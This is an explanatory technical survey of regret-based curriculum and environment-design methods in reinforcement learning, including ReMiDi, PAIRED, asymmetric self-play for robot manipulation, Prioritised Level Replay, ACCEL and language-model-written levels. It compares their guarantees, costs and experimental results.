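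*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that hidden information causes irreducible regret only when situations that look alike require different actions. If both doors led to the prize, the learner's regret would be zero even though it still couldn't tell the two levels apart.

A poor estimate of regret can hide the problem. A reference agent that also has to guess would find the prize half the time, so on average it would do no better than the learner. But PAIRED compares the reference agent's best result from several attempts with the learner's average, so its regret estimate still includes most of the 0.5.

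### A stricter version of minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues keep the original guarantee and add requirements for levels that the learner can tell apart from the worst ones. They define a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy using a sequence of games. Let Θ be the set of all levels. A setter's support is the set of levels it chooses with positive probability, and a history is the sequence of observations and actions so far in an episode.

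The sequence starts with an equilibrium (π₁, Λ₁) of the ordinary minimax regret game, where Λ₁ is the setter's distribution over levels. In game i, the setter may choose only levels outside the supports of Λ₁ to Λᵢ₋₁. The learner must act as πᵢ₋₁ does after any history that πᵢ₋₁ could produce on those earlier levels, but may act differently after any other history. The equilibrium of this game gives πᵢ and Λᵢ. The process ends when the supports together cover Θ, and the last policy is Bayesian level-perfect.

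In the door example, the first game fixes how the learner behaves in front of the doors, where it chooses at random. The second game removes both door levels, so the setter turns to the maze. The learner can recognise the maze from its first observation, so it is free to change its behaviour there, and its regret falls from 0.3 to 0. Beukman and colleagues prove that each step keeps the policy a minimax regret policy over all levels, leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged, and never raises the largest regret on the rest.

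They give an example of what can go wrong without the restriction to new histories. An agent is in one of two levels and sees a signal that identifies the level correctly 99% of the time. It then bets $100 on which level it is in. Following the signal has an expected return of $98 on either level, so its regret is only $2. If the agent recalculated minimax regret after seeing the signal, it would find that both levels were still possible and would toss a coin. Its regret over the whole game would then be $100.

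Their algorithm, ReMiDi, follows the definition:

1. Create a new setter and a new policy.
2. Sample a level from the new setter. Play it with a combined policy, which uses the earlier policy after histories that could occur on earlier setters' levels and the new policy after all others.
3. Update the new policy and setter only if the resulting history could not have occurred on the earlier levels.
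4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pair reaches equilibrium, then store both.
5. Return to step 1, and stop when the setters' supports cover every level.

In practice, Beukman and colleagues replaced each setter with a store of high-regret levels selected from random ones. They used no more than four stores and trained for a fixed number of updates instead of testing for equilibrium. They also trained a single network, changing it only on the parts of episodes that differed from earlier levels. This version does not completely prevent those changes from affecting the learner's earlier behaviour.

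### How ReMiDi performed

The smallest test had six levels, two actions and rewards with a magnitude of at most 1. When each level had its own observation, ordinary regret training brought regret to zero on all six. Beukman and colleagues then grouped the levels into pairs that shared an observation. The ordinary setter soon chose only the pair with the largest rewards, where the irreducible regret is 1. On each of the other pairs, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.175, which ReMiDi reached and ordinary training did not.

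The clearest result came from a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. On visible levels, the learner can see which lever is correct and earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On hidden levels it can't, and the rewards are 10 and −10. A random guess on a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible level is never more than 2, so an ordinary setter concentrates on hidden levels. ReMiDi and the ordinary method both succeeded on about one in 64 hidden levels, which is the best possible rate. ReMiDi was also right on every visible level, but the ordinary learner had barely trained on those and in effect guessed.

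Results on mazes were less extreme. When the level space included the T-shaped mazes, ordinary regret training used them almost exclusively and did worse than ReMiDi on standard test mazes. In another test, the setter could replace the learner's observations with zeros. Ordinary training used these levels almost exclusively, yet its learner still solved many of the test mazes when given normal observations, though fewer than ReMiDi's. Stagnation therefore does less harm when practice on the irreducible levels teaches skills that are useful on other levels.

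Beukman and colleagues also trained four simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk despite disturbances to its actions. On others it had to guess a hidden correct action, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. They then measured walking without disturbances, averaged over ten runs:

| Robot | Ordinary regret training | Minimax training | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
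| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These differences are far larger than the variation between runs, but Beukman and colleagues designed every test around irreducible regret. They note that stagnation has not been a major problem on many earlier benchmarks, either because one policy can do well on every level or because the regret estimates are inaccurate. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a history could have occurred on an earlier level, which is easy in a small deterministic simulator but may be impractical elsewhere. Because each refinement needs its own equilibrium, the method relies more heavily on convergence than ordinary regret training does.

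### Proving that training converges

Monette and colleagues provided the field's first convergence guarantee by simplifying the setter's task. Their setter does not build levels. It chooses a list of probabilities y for a fixed set of N levels, and the training problem becomes

minimise over x, maximise over y: Σᵢ yᵢ · Regret(πₓ, θᵢ) + αH(y),

where x is the learner's network weights and H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. For a fixed learner, the entropy bonus gives the setter's problem a single peak. The setter can climb towards it quickly by gradient steps while the learner changes much more slowly.

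The theorem assumes finite episodes, bounded rewards, a smooth policy network that keeps some randomness, and a minimum probability for every level. Under these assumptions, training finds a policy at which the slope of the worst-case objective is less than a chosen tolerance ε. This takes at most on the order of Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + ℓ³/(αε⁴) steps, where Δ measures how far the starting policy is from the best one and ℓ measures how sharply the slope can change. Halving ε multiplies the second term by 16.

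A policy may meet the small-slope condition while failing nearly everywhere, because if a learner almost never reaches the goal, small changes to its weights hardly affect its return. The theorem also guarantees only that some policy during training meets the condition, which may not be the last one. The entropy bonus can raise the objective above the true worst-case regret by up to α ln N. With the settings for regret on MiniGrid, α = 0.032 and N = 4,000, this is about 0.27, on a task where a run earns at most 1.

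The version that Monette and colleagues recommend in practice departs from the theorem by training with PPO and often replacing levels in the set during training. In ten runs on MiniGrid, where a program can calculate the true regret, it clearly beat the other methods on the hardest solvable levels. On XLand-MiniGrid, a harder benchmark, it showed a large improvement only when the setter's reward was learnability, which the theorem does not cover because the game is no longer zero-sum. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the method's design than for the guarantee.

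Convergence would not solve the problem of the two doors either. Apart from the minimum probability, the entropy bonus makes the setter choose each level in proportion to exp(regret/α). With α = 0.032, it would choose the maze with a regret of 0.3 about once for every 500 times it chose a given door level. Beukman and colleagues argue that, in general, a stronger entropy bonus would send the learner to neglected levels more often, but the setter would still spend much of the training on levels where the learner has nothing left to learn.

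## Having the setter reach its own goals first

In AMIGo (Campero et al.) and Goal GAN (Florensa et al.), the setter proposes goals without reaching them, so some may be impossible. Asymmetric self-play avoids this by making the setter act first. The setter controls the same body as the learner in the same environment, and the state where it stops becomes the learner's goal. Every goal therefore has at least one solution, the path the setter took.

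### Rewards based on time

Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. Let t_A be the number of steps the setter takes before it stops, and t_B the number the learner then takes to complete the task. Their rewards are:

- Learner: −γt_B
- Setter: γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here γ scales these rewards to match those of the target task and is not a discount factor. The setter and learner share a limit of t_max steps, so if the learner fails, t_B is set to t_max − t_A.

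Suppose t_max is 30, γ is 1, and the learner can take the shortest route to anything up to 5 steps away but can't reach anything farther. The setter also takes the shortest route.

| Distance to the goal | Setter's steps | Learner's steps | Setter's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 24 (fails) | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 (fails) | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 (fails) | 0 |

When the learner fails, the setter's reward is 30 − 2t_A, so its best choice is the nearest goal the learner can't reach. Once the learner has mastered goals 6 steps away, those goals give the setter no reward, and its best choice becomes a goal 7 steps away, which gives a reward of 16. This produces a curriculum without anyone defining what makes a task difficult.

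The setter's reward is a form of regret. If a policy's return is minus the number of steps it takes, t_B − t_A is the setter's return minus the learner's. The setter therefore also serves as the reference agent, which rules out the coordination failures that can occur in PAIRED, where the setter and reference agent are separate.

Having the setter reach its own goals first makes an equilibrium easier to analyse. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, at equilibrium, the learner can get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps, provided that the environment has finitely many states and deterministic moves and the learner stores a separate choice for every pair of current state and target. The setter earns zero at equilibrium, because if the learner took longer than the setter on some task, the learner could do better by switching to the shortest route. The learner must also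 be fast on tasks the setter never proposes, because otherwise the setter could earn a positive reward by proposing one and taking the shortest route itself.

The argument leaves out the step limit. In the example above, a goal 15 or more steps away earns the setter nothing even if the learner fails, so the setter has no reason to propose it. The argument also allows each side to switch to a completely different policy, whereas real training makes small changes to a policy. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that with small changes the conclusion holds only for tasks the setter already sometimes proposes, and that they can guarantee nothing with neural networks.

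The setter can also fall behind. Suppose the learner's range grows from 5 steps to 12 while the setter is still choosing goals 6 steps away. The setter now gets no reward for goals up to 12 steps away, and only goals 13 or 14 steps away earn it any. If it never happens to go that far, it has no signal to learn from. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a companion paper to Goal GAN, demonstrates this with an artificial learner that can return to the goal from anywhere within a fixed radius. The setter learned to stop just outside the radius, but when the experimenters enlarged the radius, the setter kept stopping in the same place and earned no reward.

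Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that this depends on a sudden jump in the learner's ability, which is unlikely in practice. But the companion paper also tested the game with a real learner, a point moving through a G-shaped maze. The learner improved faster than one trained from random starting points, yet it never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of starting points. The reward may not be the only cause, because the setter drew its movements from a single bell curve, which tended to send it in one direction.

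### Repeating a task or reversing it

The game has two versions. In the repeat version, the environment resets after the setter stops, and the learner has to reach the setter's final state from the same starting point. In the reverse version, the learner takes over where the setter stopped and has to restore the original state. The reverse version needs no reset, but it only makes sense if undoing an action takes about as much effort as doing it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version for a car in a steep valley, because the setter would have to work to climb the slope while the learner could just roll back down.

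The simplest experiment used the reverse version in a hallway with 25 positions and a limit of 30 steps. In the test, the learner had to walk from one random position to another and stop there. Ordinary policy-gradient training rarely succeeded at first, so it learned slowly. A setter that moved at random helped at the beginning, but the learner never practised long trips and ended up much worse than with a trained setter. Self-play did about as well as a tuned bonus for visiting rarely seen positions.

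A harder experiment used a grid divided by a wall with a door. The learner had to reach a flag on the far side. It started in the dark, able to see only the light switch, and had to turn on the light, open the door with a second switch and walk through. When the repeat version made up a fifth of its training, the learner needed far fewer attempts at the flag task than one trained on that task alone. In a run that Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined closely, the setter at first touched nothing, then set tasks that involved one object, then two, then three, whereas a random setter never used more than one.

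Which version worked better depended on how the self-play games began. When the light was initially off in half of them, the repeat version worked well. When it was off in only 30%, the repeat version did poorly and the reverse version did well. With the light usually on at the start, the setter in the reverse version would turn it off and the learner would have to turn it back on, as the flag task required. In the repeat version, the learner usually began with the light on, so it got little practice at finding the switch in the dark. The rules of the game therefore affect which skills the learner practises and which tasks self-play prepares it for.

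### OpenAI's robot arm

Sukhbaatar and colleagues mixed self-play with practice on the target task. In 2021, OpenAI's robotics team trained a learner on self-play alone. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation*, used a simulated robot arm that rearranges objects on a table. An episode works as follows:

1. The simulator scatters objects on the table and gives the setter and the learner identical copies of the scene.
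2. The setter moves the arm for a fixed number of steps, 100 in the experiments with blocks. The final arrangement is the goal. If no object has moved, or one has fallen off the table, the goal is invalid and the episode ends.
3. The learner tries to reproduce the arrangement, with every object within 4 cm and about 11 degrees of its target. It earns 1 point for each object it puts in place, loses the point if it moves the object away again, and earns 5 more when everything is in place.
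4. The setter receives its reward and sets another goal, up to a total of five. After the learner's first failure, its remaining turns count as failures, but the setter continues.

The setter earns 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if the learner fails. It loses 3 if an object ends up outside the area that the arm can reach and the camera can see. Its total for each goal is therefore:

| Goal | Learner fails | Learner succeeds |
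|---|---|---|
| Valid, all objects inside the area | 6 | 1 |
| Valid, an object outside the area | 3 | −2 |
| Invalid | 0 | 0 |

The learner never attempts an invalid goal, so both entries in the last row are the same. The 3-point penalty discourages goals outside the area but doesn't rule them out, because the setter would still gain from one that raised the learner's chance of failure by more than 60 percentage points.

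This reward doesn't depend on time, so the setter earns as much from a goal far beyond the learner's ability as from one just beyond it. Plappert and colleagues also tried the time-based reward from 2017 in their system and found very similar performance, so the setter's preference for the easiest unsolved goal, central to the 2017 design, was not essential here. The fixed number of steps probably helped keep the goals manageable, and when the learner failed a goal, it could still learn from it by copying the setter.

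This copying works by treating the setter's path as a demonstration of how to reach its final state. The learner minimises its usual PPO loss plus 0.5 times an imitation loss,

L = −E[clip(π(a | s, g) / π_old(a | s, g), 0.8, 1.2)],

where a is the setter's action, π is the learner's current policy and π_old is its policy when the games took place. If π_old gave the setter's action a probability of 0.10, the loss stops encouraging that action once its probability reaches 0.12. This keeps a batch of demonstrations from changing the policy too abruptly.

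The learner copies the setter only after failing to reach the goal itself. The setter may have reached its final state by accident or by a roundabout route, so a learner that can already reach the goal has little to gain from copying it.

In 20% of games, the setter or learner plays against an earlier version of its opponent. This makes training more stable and helps prevent forgetting, which can be a problem in many such systems.

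### What the robot learned to do

Plappert and colleagues tested the learner zero-shot, with no practice on the test tasks. The four tasks were to push one or two blocks to set positions, turn them so that each lettered face pointed the right way, hold one in the air, and stack one on the other, and the learner had learned to do them all.

For comparison, Plappert and colleagues trained other policies directly on a mixture of these four tasks. Without a curriculum, the policy made no progress. It learned only to push and turn a single block when the goals moved gradually further away, and it learned nothing when lifting and stacking goals were slowly made more common. A policy trained with both kinds of curriculum still couldn't pick up or stack blocks. The researchers spent some time trying to improve these curricula. They note that the tasks were easier on a smaller table and when the blocks'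 rotation didn't matter, so the curricula might have worked in a simpler setting.

A larger experiment used up to ten objects from a library of 3D models and gave the policies camera images. Each policy required 256 GPUs. The learner then faced objects it had never seen, in tasks such as setting a table, placing chess pieces and standing dominoes in a curve. It did reasonably well on many of these, but struggled to trap rolling balls, assemble a rainbow from curved pieces and stack more than three blocks. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the block tests provided, because both the objects and the goals were new.

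The setter also found goals that the designers hadn't thought of. For example, it lifted several blocks at once, and it built a tower and steadied it with a joint of the arm. The learner eventually mastered such goals with help from the setter's demonstrations.

Plappert and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. Without imitation, the learner failed completely on all four block tasks. Using one goal per episode instead of five made learning much slower and less stable. Copying the setter even when the learner had succeeded made the turning task noticeably unstable. Removing the clipping had the smallest effect. It slightly slowed learning on lifting and stacking and caused some instability midway through training.

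### How much the choice of goals adds

The self-play learner failed without imitation, so adversarial goals were not enough by themselves. This also complicates the comparison with hand-made curricula, because the self-play learner had a setter's goals and demonstrations, while the other policies had neither. Demonstrations might have helped the policies trained on hand-made curricula too.

A more informative test would keep the imitation but use a setter that isn't rewarded for the learner's failures. Plappert and colleagues did not report such a test. The adversarial reward probably matters, because an arm moving at random would rarely stack two blocks and so would produce few demonstrations worth copying. The 2017 experiments support this, since they used no imitation and random setters taught the learner much less than trained ones. But those experiments can't establish how much of the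 robot arm's success came from the setter's reward.

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial comparison. The researchers used OpenAI's game, including the imitation, to train a simulated Franka arm to move a cube. The learner's policy combined four basic movement policies, weighted according to the goal. For each new task, the researchers froze the four policies and trained a new network to combine them.

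They also trained policies on each task without self-play. Some of these used hindsight relabelling, which treats a state reached in a failed attempt as if it had been the goal. Like the setter's demonstrations, this gives the learner examples of reaching a goal, but it requires no setter. The table gives success rates in simulation, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Self-play only | Self-play, then task training | Task training with relabelling | Task training only |
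|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger work area | 94% | 83% | 58% | 2% |
| Target in the air | 94% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Gripper locked shut | 2% | 52% | 85% | 0% |
| Ball instead of cube | 85% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Wall in the way | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Target inside a box | 27% | 98% | 36% | 0% |

Relabelling was enough for several tasks. It outperformed self-play when the gripper was locked, because the arm had mostly learned to grasp during self-play. Successful examples seem to be essential, but they don't always have to come from a setter. The tasks with the wall and the box are better evidence for self-play, because the skills learned through it made later training succeed where relabelling mostly failed. Jansonnie and colleagues always used the adversarial reward and imitation together, so their results don't separate their effects either.

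Random goals can also be hard to beat. *It Takes Four to Tango* (Du, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) compared random goals to self-play with imitation in five simulated control environments, from walking to tossing a ball. Self-play did poorly. Random goals did well in navigation and most of the manipulation tasks, where the test goals were also random, but less well in walking and tossing, where some goals are much harder than others. Du and colleagues say self-play did poorly because it needs a great deal of experience. OpenAI ran the games in its block experiments on more than 1,800 CPUs, so self-play may do better with more computation than it had here.

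### What the method requires

The robot arm game depends on a simulator that can return every object to its exact starting position, which is impractical on a real table. Plappert and colleagues trained and tested their policies in simulation and suggested transferring the learner to a physical robot later. Jansonnie and colleagues transferred two of their own policies to a real arm. It succeeded in 83% of 103 trials in the larger work area, the same rate as in simulation, but in only 59% of 36 trials with the wall.

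The setter can propose only goals it has already reached, which guarantees that every goal has a solution but also limits the range of goals. Early in training, the setter can do very little, so the learner may spend many episodes on simple, nearly identical goals. In one of Du and colleagues' environments, a point had to move around walls, and the setter's goals clustered against them.

Du and colleagues therefore separated setting goals from reaching them. Their method has two learners and two goal generators. Each generator earns one learner's return minus the other's, as in PAIRED. A generator can propose a distant goal without learning how to reach it. But someone has to specify the space of goals, and some of those goals may be impossible. When Du and colleagues added a dimension in which the robot couldn't move, their method lost less performance than random goals or Goal GAN did.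 Self-play doesn't have this problem, because its goals are always states the setter has reached.

Accidents are harder to deal with. Suppose the setter accidentally knocks a block and it lands on its edge. The goal is valid, and the learner will probably fail to reproduce it, so the setter earns 6 points and its clumsy path becomes a demonstration. Copying only after failure removes bad examples for goals the learner can already reach, but it doesn't check the quality of the rest. A path may also depend on information the learner doesn't have. Jansonnie and colleagues let their setter sense contact and speed, which helped it discover grasping, but withheld these readings from the learner because simulated readings would differ too much from real ones.

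### A setter that reads the learner's program

Recent robotics work keeps the roles of Alice and Bob but drops the demonstration. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the learner's policy is a program that a language model writes to control a robot arm. The setter, also a language model, reads the program and the records of its runs to look for a weakness. For example, if the program locates objects only at the start of a run, the setter might move one halfway through. The learner's model then revises the program, and the system keeps the new version only if it does better on the new scene and no worse on any earlier one.

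This setter doesn't solve its own tasks, so a scene may be impossible. The setter's score for a scene is (1 − s₀) × max(0, s_end − s₀), where s₀ is the program's success rate on the scene before revision and s_end is the rate two rounds later. A rise from 20% to 80% scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a scene that stays unsolved scores zero. The setter's prompt includes its earlier scores, but its weights stay fixed.

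Yoo and colleagues added this setter to three existing systems. On altered versions of standard simulated tasks, success rates rose by 14 to 20 percentage points. They also tested one program on a real arm without further revision, with 20 attempts per condition. Successes rose from 8 to 20 on the original task, from 0 to 14 when something hid the object from the main camera, and from 0 to 20 when the target moved.

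They also tried replacing the setter's choices with random ones, a comparison missing from OpenAI's study. On 12 simulated tasks, practice on random scenes lowered success by 0.3 points, while practice on the setter's scenes raised it by 14.8. A setter that saw only the records of the runs, and not the program, raised success by 2.5 points. The choice of scenes therefore mattered, but most of the benefit depended on the setter reading the program, which it can't do in the same way when the learner is a neural network.

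## Having the setter design levels

In asymmetric self-play, the setter can pose goals only in an existing environment. A setter that designs levels changes the environment, for example by moving walls or bending a racetrack. It no longer shows that a task is possible by doing it first, so it needs another way to avoid impossible levels. Researchers have trained networks to build levels, filtered random levels, and edited levels that had proved useful. More recently, they have used language models to write levels as code.

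### Training a network to build levels

PAIRED, the 2020 method of Dennis and colleagues, trains three networks: the setter, the learner and a reference agent that is on the setter's side. Each round of maze training works as follows:

1. The setter builds a maze on a grid with 13 × 13 free squares. It chooses a square for the learner, then one for the goal, then makes 50 choices for blocks. A block placed on an occupied square has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50.
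2. The learner and the reference agent each attempt the maze several times, without seeing each other.
3. The program estimates regret as the reference agent's best return minus the learner's average return.
4. All three networks update. The setter and the reference agent receive the regret as their reward, and the learner receives minus the regret.

Suppose the learner's returns over four attempts are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0, and the reference agent's are 0.7, 0, 0.5 and 0. The estimated regret is the reference agent's best return minus the learner's average, or 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. If the setter walls off the goal, both agents get 0 on every attempt, so the setter's reward is 0. Its reward is also close to 0 for a maze that both agents always solve quickly. Dennis and colleagues used the reference agent's best attempt because this made the setter's reward less noisy.

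In another version, the learner and the reference agent received the ordinary maze reward in step 4 instead of regret. Agents trained this way learned to solve more complex mazes, probably because regret depends partly on the other agent's luck. But the learners tested on unseen mazes had trained on regret.

A setter that earns nothing for impossible mazes can learn to avoid them only if it sometimes builds better ones. Dennis and colleagues tested a setter that moved across the grid square by square, choosing whether to place the learner, the goal, a block or nothing. The mazes its learner solved had an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the original setter. They suspect that an untrained setter of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, which give it nothing to learn from. Another reason may be that placing the learner or the goal a second time moved it,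 so a setter choosing at random would leave both in the bottom row about 95% of the time, usually only a few squares apart. Many of its first mazes would then be so easy that the two agents would score about the same.

With the original setter, PAIRED was the only method in the 2020 experiments whose solvable mazes kept getting longer during training. Its learner also did best on the Labyrinth and Maze tests.

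Later experiments did not reproduce PAIRED's advantage over random levels. Jiang and colleagues point out that the random mazes in the 2020 comparison were limited to 25 blocks, half of PAIRED's limit. When they gave both methods the same limit, PAIRED did worse than random levels at both 50 and 25 blocks. At 25 blocks, PAIRED's learner earned an average return of 0.2 over eight test mazes, compared with 0.4 for the learner trained on random levels. PAIRED still did better than minimax training, which earned close to zero.

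The hopper experiment is better evidence that the reference agent helps. In that experiment, a full-strength minimax setter drove the learner's return to zero. PAIRED's setter applied the same twisting forces to the joints of the learner and the reference agent, so it gained nothing by making both fall, and the task stayed possible. PAIRED's learner also performed better when the experimenters changed the robot's mass and friction.

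### Filtering random levels

Prioritised Level Replay needs no trained setter, because its levels come from a random generator. The robust version that Jiang and colleagues developed works as follows:

1. With probability 0.5, the program draws a new random level. The learner plays it but does not update its policy.
2. Otherwise, the program picks a level from the store. The learner plays it and trains on the result.
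3. In both cases, the program uses the attempt to estimate the learner's regret, which becomes the level's score.
4. A new level goes into the store if there is room. If the store is full, the new level replaces the one least likely to be replayed, provided the new level has a higher score.

The store holds 4,000 mazes or, in a car-racing experiment, 8,000 tracks. The probability of picking a stored level is

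P = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_stale.

For mazes, P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1. P_stale is proportional to the time since the program last picked the level. Jiang and colleagues set both ρ and β to 0.3. With these settings, the top-ranked maze accounts for about 61% of replays and the next for about 6%, and staleness adds a little to each. The order keeps changing because each replay updates the level's score.

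The staleness term is there because a level's score reflects how the learner did when it last played that level. If the program never returned to low-scoring levels, their scores would stay low even if the learner forgot how to solve them. In tests on Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, *Prioritized Level Replay* found that replay helped only when the program chose levels by both score and staleness.

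The original method also trained the learner on the new random levels. These updates weaken the minimax regret guarantee, although removing them seems wasteful. In roughly the example that Jiang and colleagues give, 100 levels look alike and two of them are special. One policy earns 1 on the first special level and 0 everywhere else, and another does the same for the second. A learner that picks between these two specialists at random has a largest regret of 0.5. Two compromise policies each earn 0.52 on a different special level, 0 on the other, and 0.26 on each of the remaining 98. Picking between them at random gives a largest regret of 0.74.

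If the learner trains only on the two special levels, where regret is highest, the specialists average 0.5 and the compromises 0.26. If half of its training levels are random, the averages become 0.255 and 0.26, so the learner does slightly better with the compromises, even though their worst-case regret is much higher.

The experiments support leaving out these updates. After 250 million steps of maze training, the robust version earned an average return of 0.6 on the eight test mazes, compared with 0.5 for the original version, even though it had made only half as many updates. With twice as many steps, which made the number of updates equal, it reached 0.7, a statistically significant improvement over the original.

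The car-racing results were clearer. Each training track was a closed curve defined by up to 12 points, and the learner drove using only images from above. Jiang and colleagues tested it on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, which are too complex to draw with 12 points. The table shows average returns over ten runs.

| Training method | Average return on Formula One tracks |
|---|---|
| Robust replay | 534 |
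| Original replay | 408 |
| Random levels | 341 |
| PAIRED | 19 |

Both versions of replay used the same scoring method, so the difference between them very probably comes from the updates on random levels. Robust replay also did better than AttentionAgent, the best earlier car-racing agent, which scored 477 after more than 400 times as many steps, though that score comes from a single trained agent. PAIRED did badly because its setter found simple tracks that happened to suit the reference agent better than the learner.

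### Editing levels that already work

Random search starts from nothing each time, so it can't build on a good level it has already found. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, addressed this with a method called ACCEL, which adds small random edits to robust replay. In mazes it works as follows:

1. The program fills part of the store with empty rooms.
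2. In 80% of rounds, it picks a stored maze in the same way as Prioritised Level Replay, and the learner trains on it.
3. It then makes five random edits to that maze. Each edit adds a block, removes one or moves the goal.
4. The learner plays the edited maze without updating its policy. If the estimated regret is high enough, the edited maze goes into the store.
5. In the other 20% of rounds, the program creates a new empty room and scores it, again without training the learner on it.

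Parker-Holder and colleagues show one sequence of edits from a small grid world where touching lava ends the episode with no reward. At first, the learner had a direct path to the goal. Edits then added lava along the sides, gradually narrowing the path to a corridor. Later edits filled the corridor with lava, so the learner had to find a way around. Each of these levels had a high score when ACCEL created it.

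Four saved copies of a maze learner, from different stages of training, attempted successive versions of one maze. All four could solve the version from generation 27, but only the two most recent copies got a high return on the version from generation 63. Edits can make mazes more varied as well as harder. Three descendants of one maze looked similar from the starting square, but in one the goal was to the left, in another the left path was blocked, and in the third the learner could approach the goal by going up or left. The learner therefore had to explore rather than rely on a memorised route.

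ACCEL assumes that a small edit usually causes a small change in regret, though a single block can seal off the goal. An impossible maze should get a low score and stay out of the store, so a bad edit mostly wastes some simulation time.

The table shows success rates on human-designed test mazes, averaged over five runs. In this experiment, random levels contained between 0 and 60 blocks. PAIRED and minimax training ran for about 30,000 updates, and the other methods ran for 20,000.

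| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze | Average of 12 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| Robust replay | 55% | 54% | 71% |
| Random levels | 45% | 43% | 62% |
| PAIRED | 45% | 2% | 39% |
| Minimax | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Parker-Holder and colleagues used Labyrinth, Maze and one other test maze to choose the methods' settings, so those three were not truly held out. This doesn't explain ACCEL's lead, since it averaged 91% on the other nine mazes, compared with 72% for robust replay.

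The learners were also tested on mazes much larger than their training grids, which measured 15 × 15 squares including the border. On 51 × 51 mazes, ACCEL's learner succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for robust replay's, and the other methods failed. The successful learners roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that works in any maze whose walls are all connected. On 101 × 101 mazes, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8%, compared with 4% for both robust replay and random levels.

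Much of the improvement seems to come from the edits. In a shorter experiment that began with random mazes, ACCEL averaged 79%. When Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced each edited maze with an extra random one, the average fell to 58%. They also trained a network to choose the edits that would most increase the score, but it averaged 74%, slightly worse than random edits.

For a simulated two-legged walker, each edit changed terrain features such as the height of stumps or the width of gaps. ACCEL's learner earned an average return of 203 over six kinds of terrain, about twice robust replay's 102.5. ACCEL's average fell to 141 when it started with random terrain instead of easy terrain. In mazes, the choice of starting levels made little difference.

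### What each method costs and where it fits

PAIRED takes the longest of these methods to run, because it trains a second agent and a setter as well as the learner. In the maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues, 250 million steps took about 40 hours on a GPU with random levels, 50 with minimax training, 100 with replay and 160 with PAIRED. The setter is also hard to train, because it makes 52 choices before it receives a reward and has to learn which of them mattered.

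Replay and editing avoid this problem but need extra simulation to score levels. Robust replay spends half of its steps on levels that don't train the learner. For the same number of learner updates in mazes, robust replay used 327 million steps and ACCEL used 369 million, about 13% more. Both methods also need a simulator that can recreate a stored level exactly.

Replay is a good first choice when a random generator sometimes produces the structures the learner needs to practise. Random racetracks, for instance, occasionally include hairpin bends.

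Random search rarely finds useful levels in larger design spaces. Editing can help there if small changes usually have small effects and there is an easy level to start from. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that an easy level may be hard to identify. In hide-and-seek, for example, one may need a complicated layout. The store can also fill with descendants of a few early levels. In the lava world, the learner did better with a larger store and a steady supply of new levels, which kept the store more varied.

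A trained setter could in principle learn to build levels that random search would almost never find. But so far, PAIRED has performed worse than replay in mazes and car racing, and the trained editor did no better than random edits. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be a poor way to optimise this kind of setter.

These methods all train one learner to handle many levels. POET, an older evolutionary method, may be better for solving a few extreme levels. Jiang explains that POET trains a population of specialists, while ACCEL trains a single general agent. The specialists may solve levels that are too hard for ACCEL's agent, but they may also fail on levels unlike their own. POET also needs far more computation. In the walker experiments, ACCEL used less than 0.5% as many simulation steps as POET.

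### Setters that write levels as code

Adding a block or raising a stump changes only what the designer has made adjustable. A language model that writes code can also change a game's rules, the player's starting equipment and the goal. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully tested this in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, published in February 2026. Their method, DiCode, trains a learner to play Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down through underground floors. DiCode works as follows:

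1. The program picks a parent level that the learner solves at least half the time. The parent must have no descendants yet, or only descendants that the learner solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these candidates, levels with higher learnability, p(1 − p), are more likely to be picked.
2. The language model reads a description of the parent, along with the learner's success rates on that level and in the real game. It then describes a new level in words.
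3. The model turns this description into a Python program, which sets the layout, starting equipment, rules and goal.
4. The learner plays the level briefly to check that the program runs. DiCode discards broken programs without trying to repair them.
5. The learner trains on a mixture of new levels, replayed levels and the real game, which always gets 20% of the simulation steps.

The learner earns a bonus for reaching the level's goal, worth at least twice its recent average return in the real game. Without the bonus, the learner would tend to collect easy rewards, such as those for eating and gathering, and ignore the goal. The language model would then be unable to distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the learner hadn't tried to solve.

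One early level taught the learner to make iron armour, with the necessary workstations already built and extra materials nearby. Once the learner was doing well, the model wrote a new version that removed this help and added to the goal. Later levels added more monsters and then required the learner to reach the second underground floor. The learner's average success rate on its practice levels stayed near 50% throughout training.

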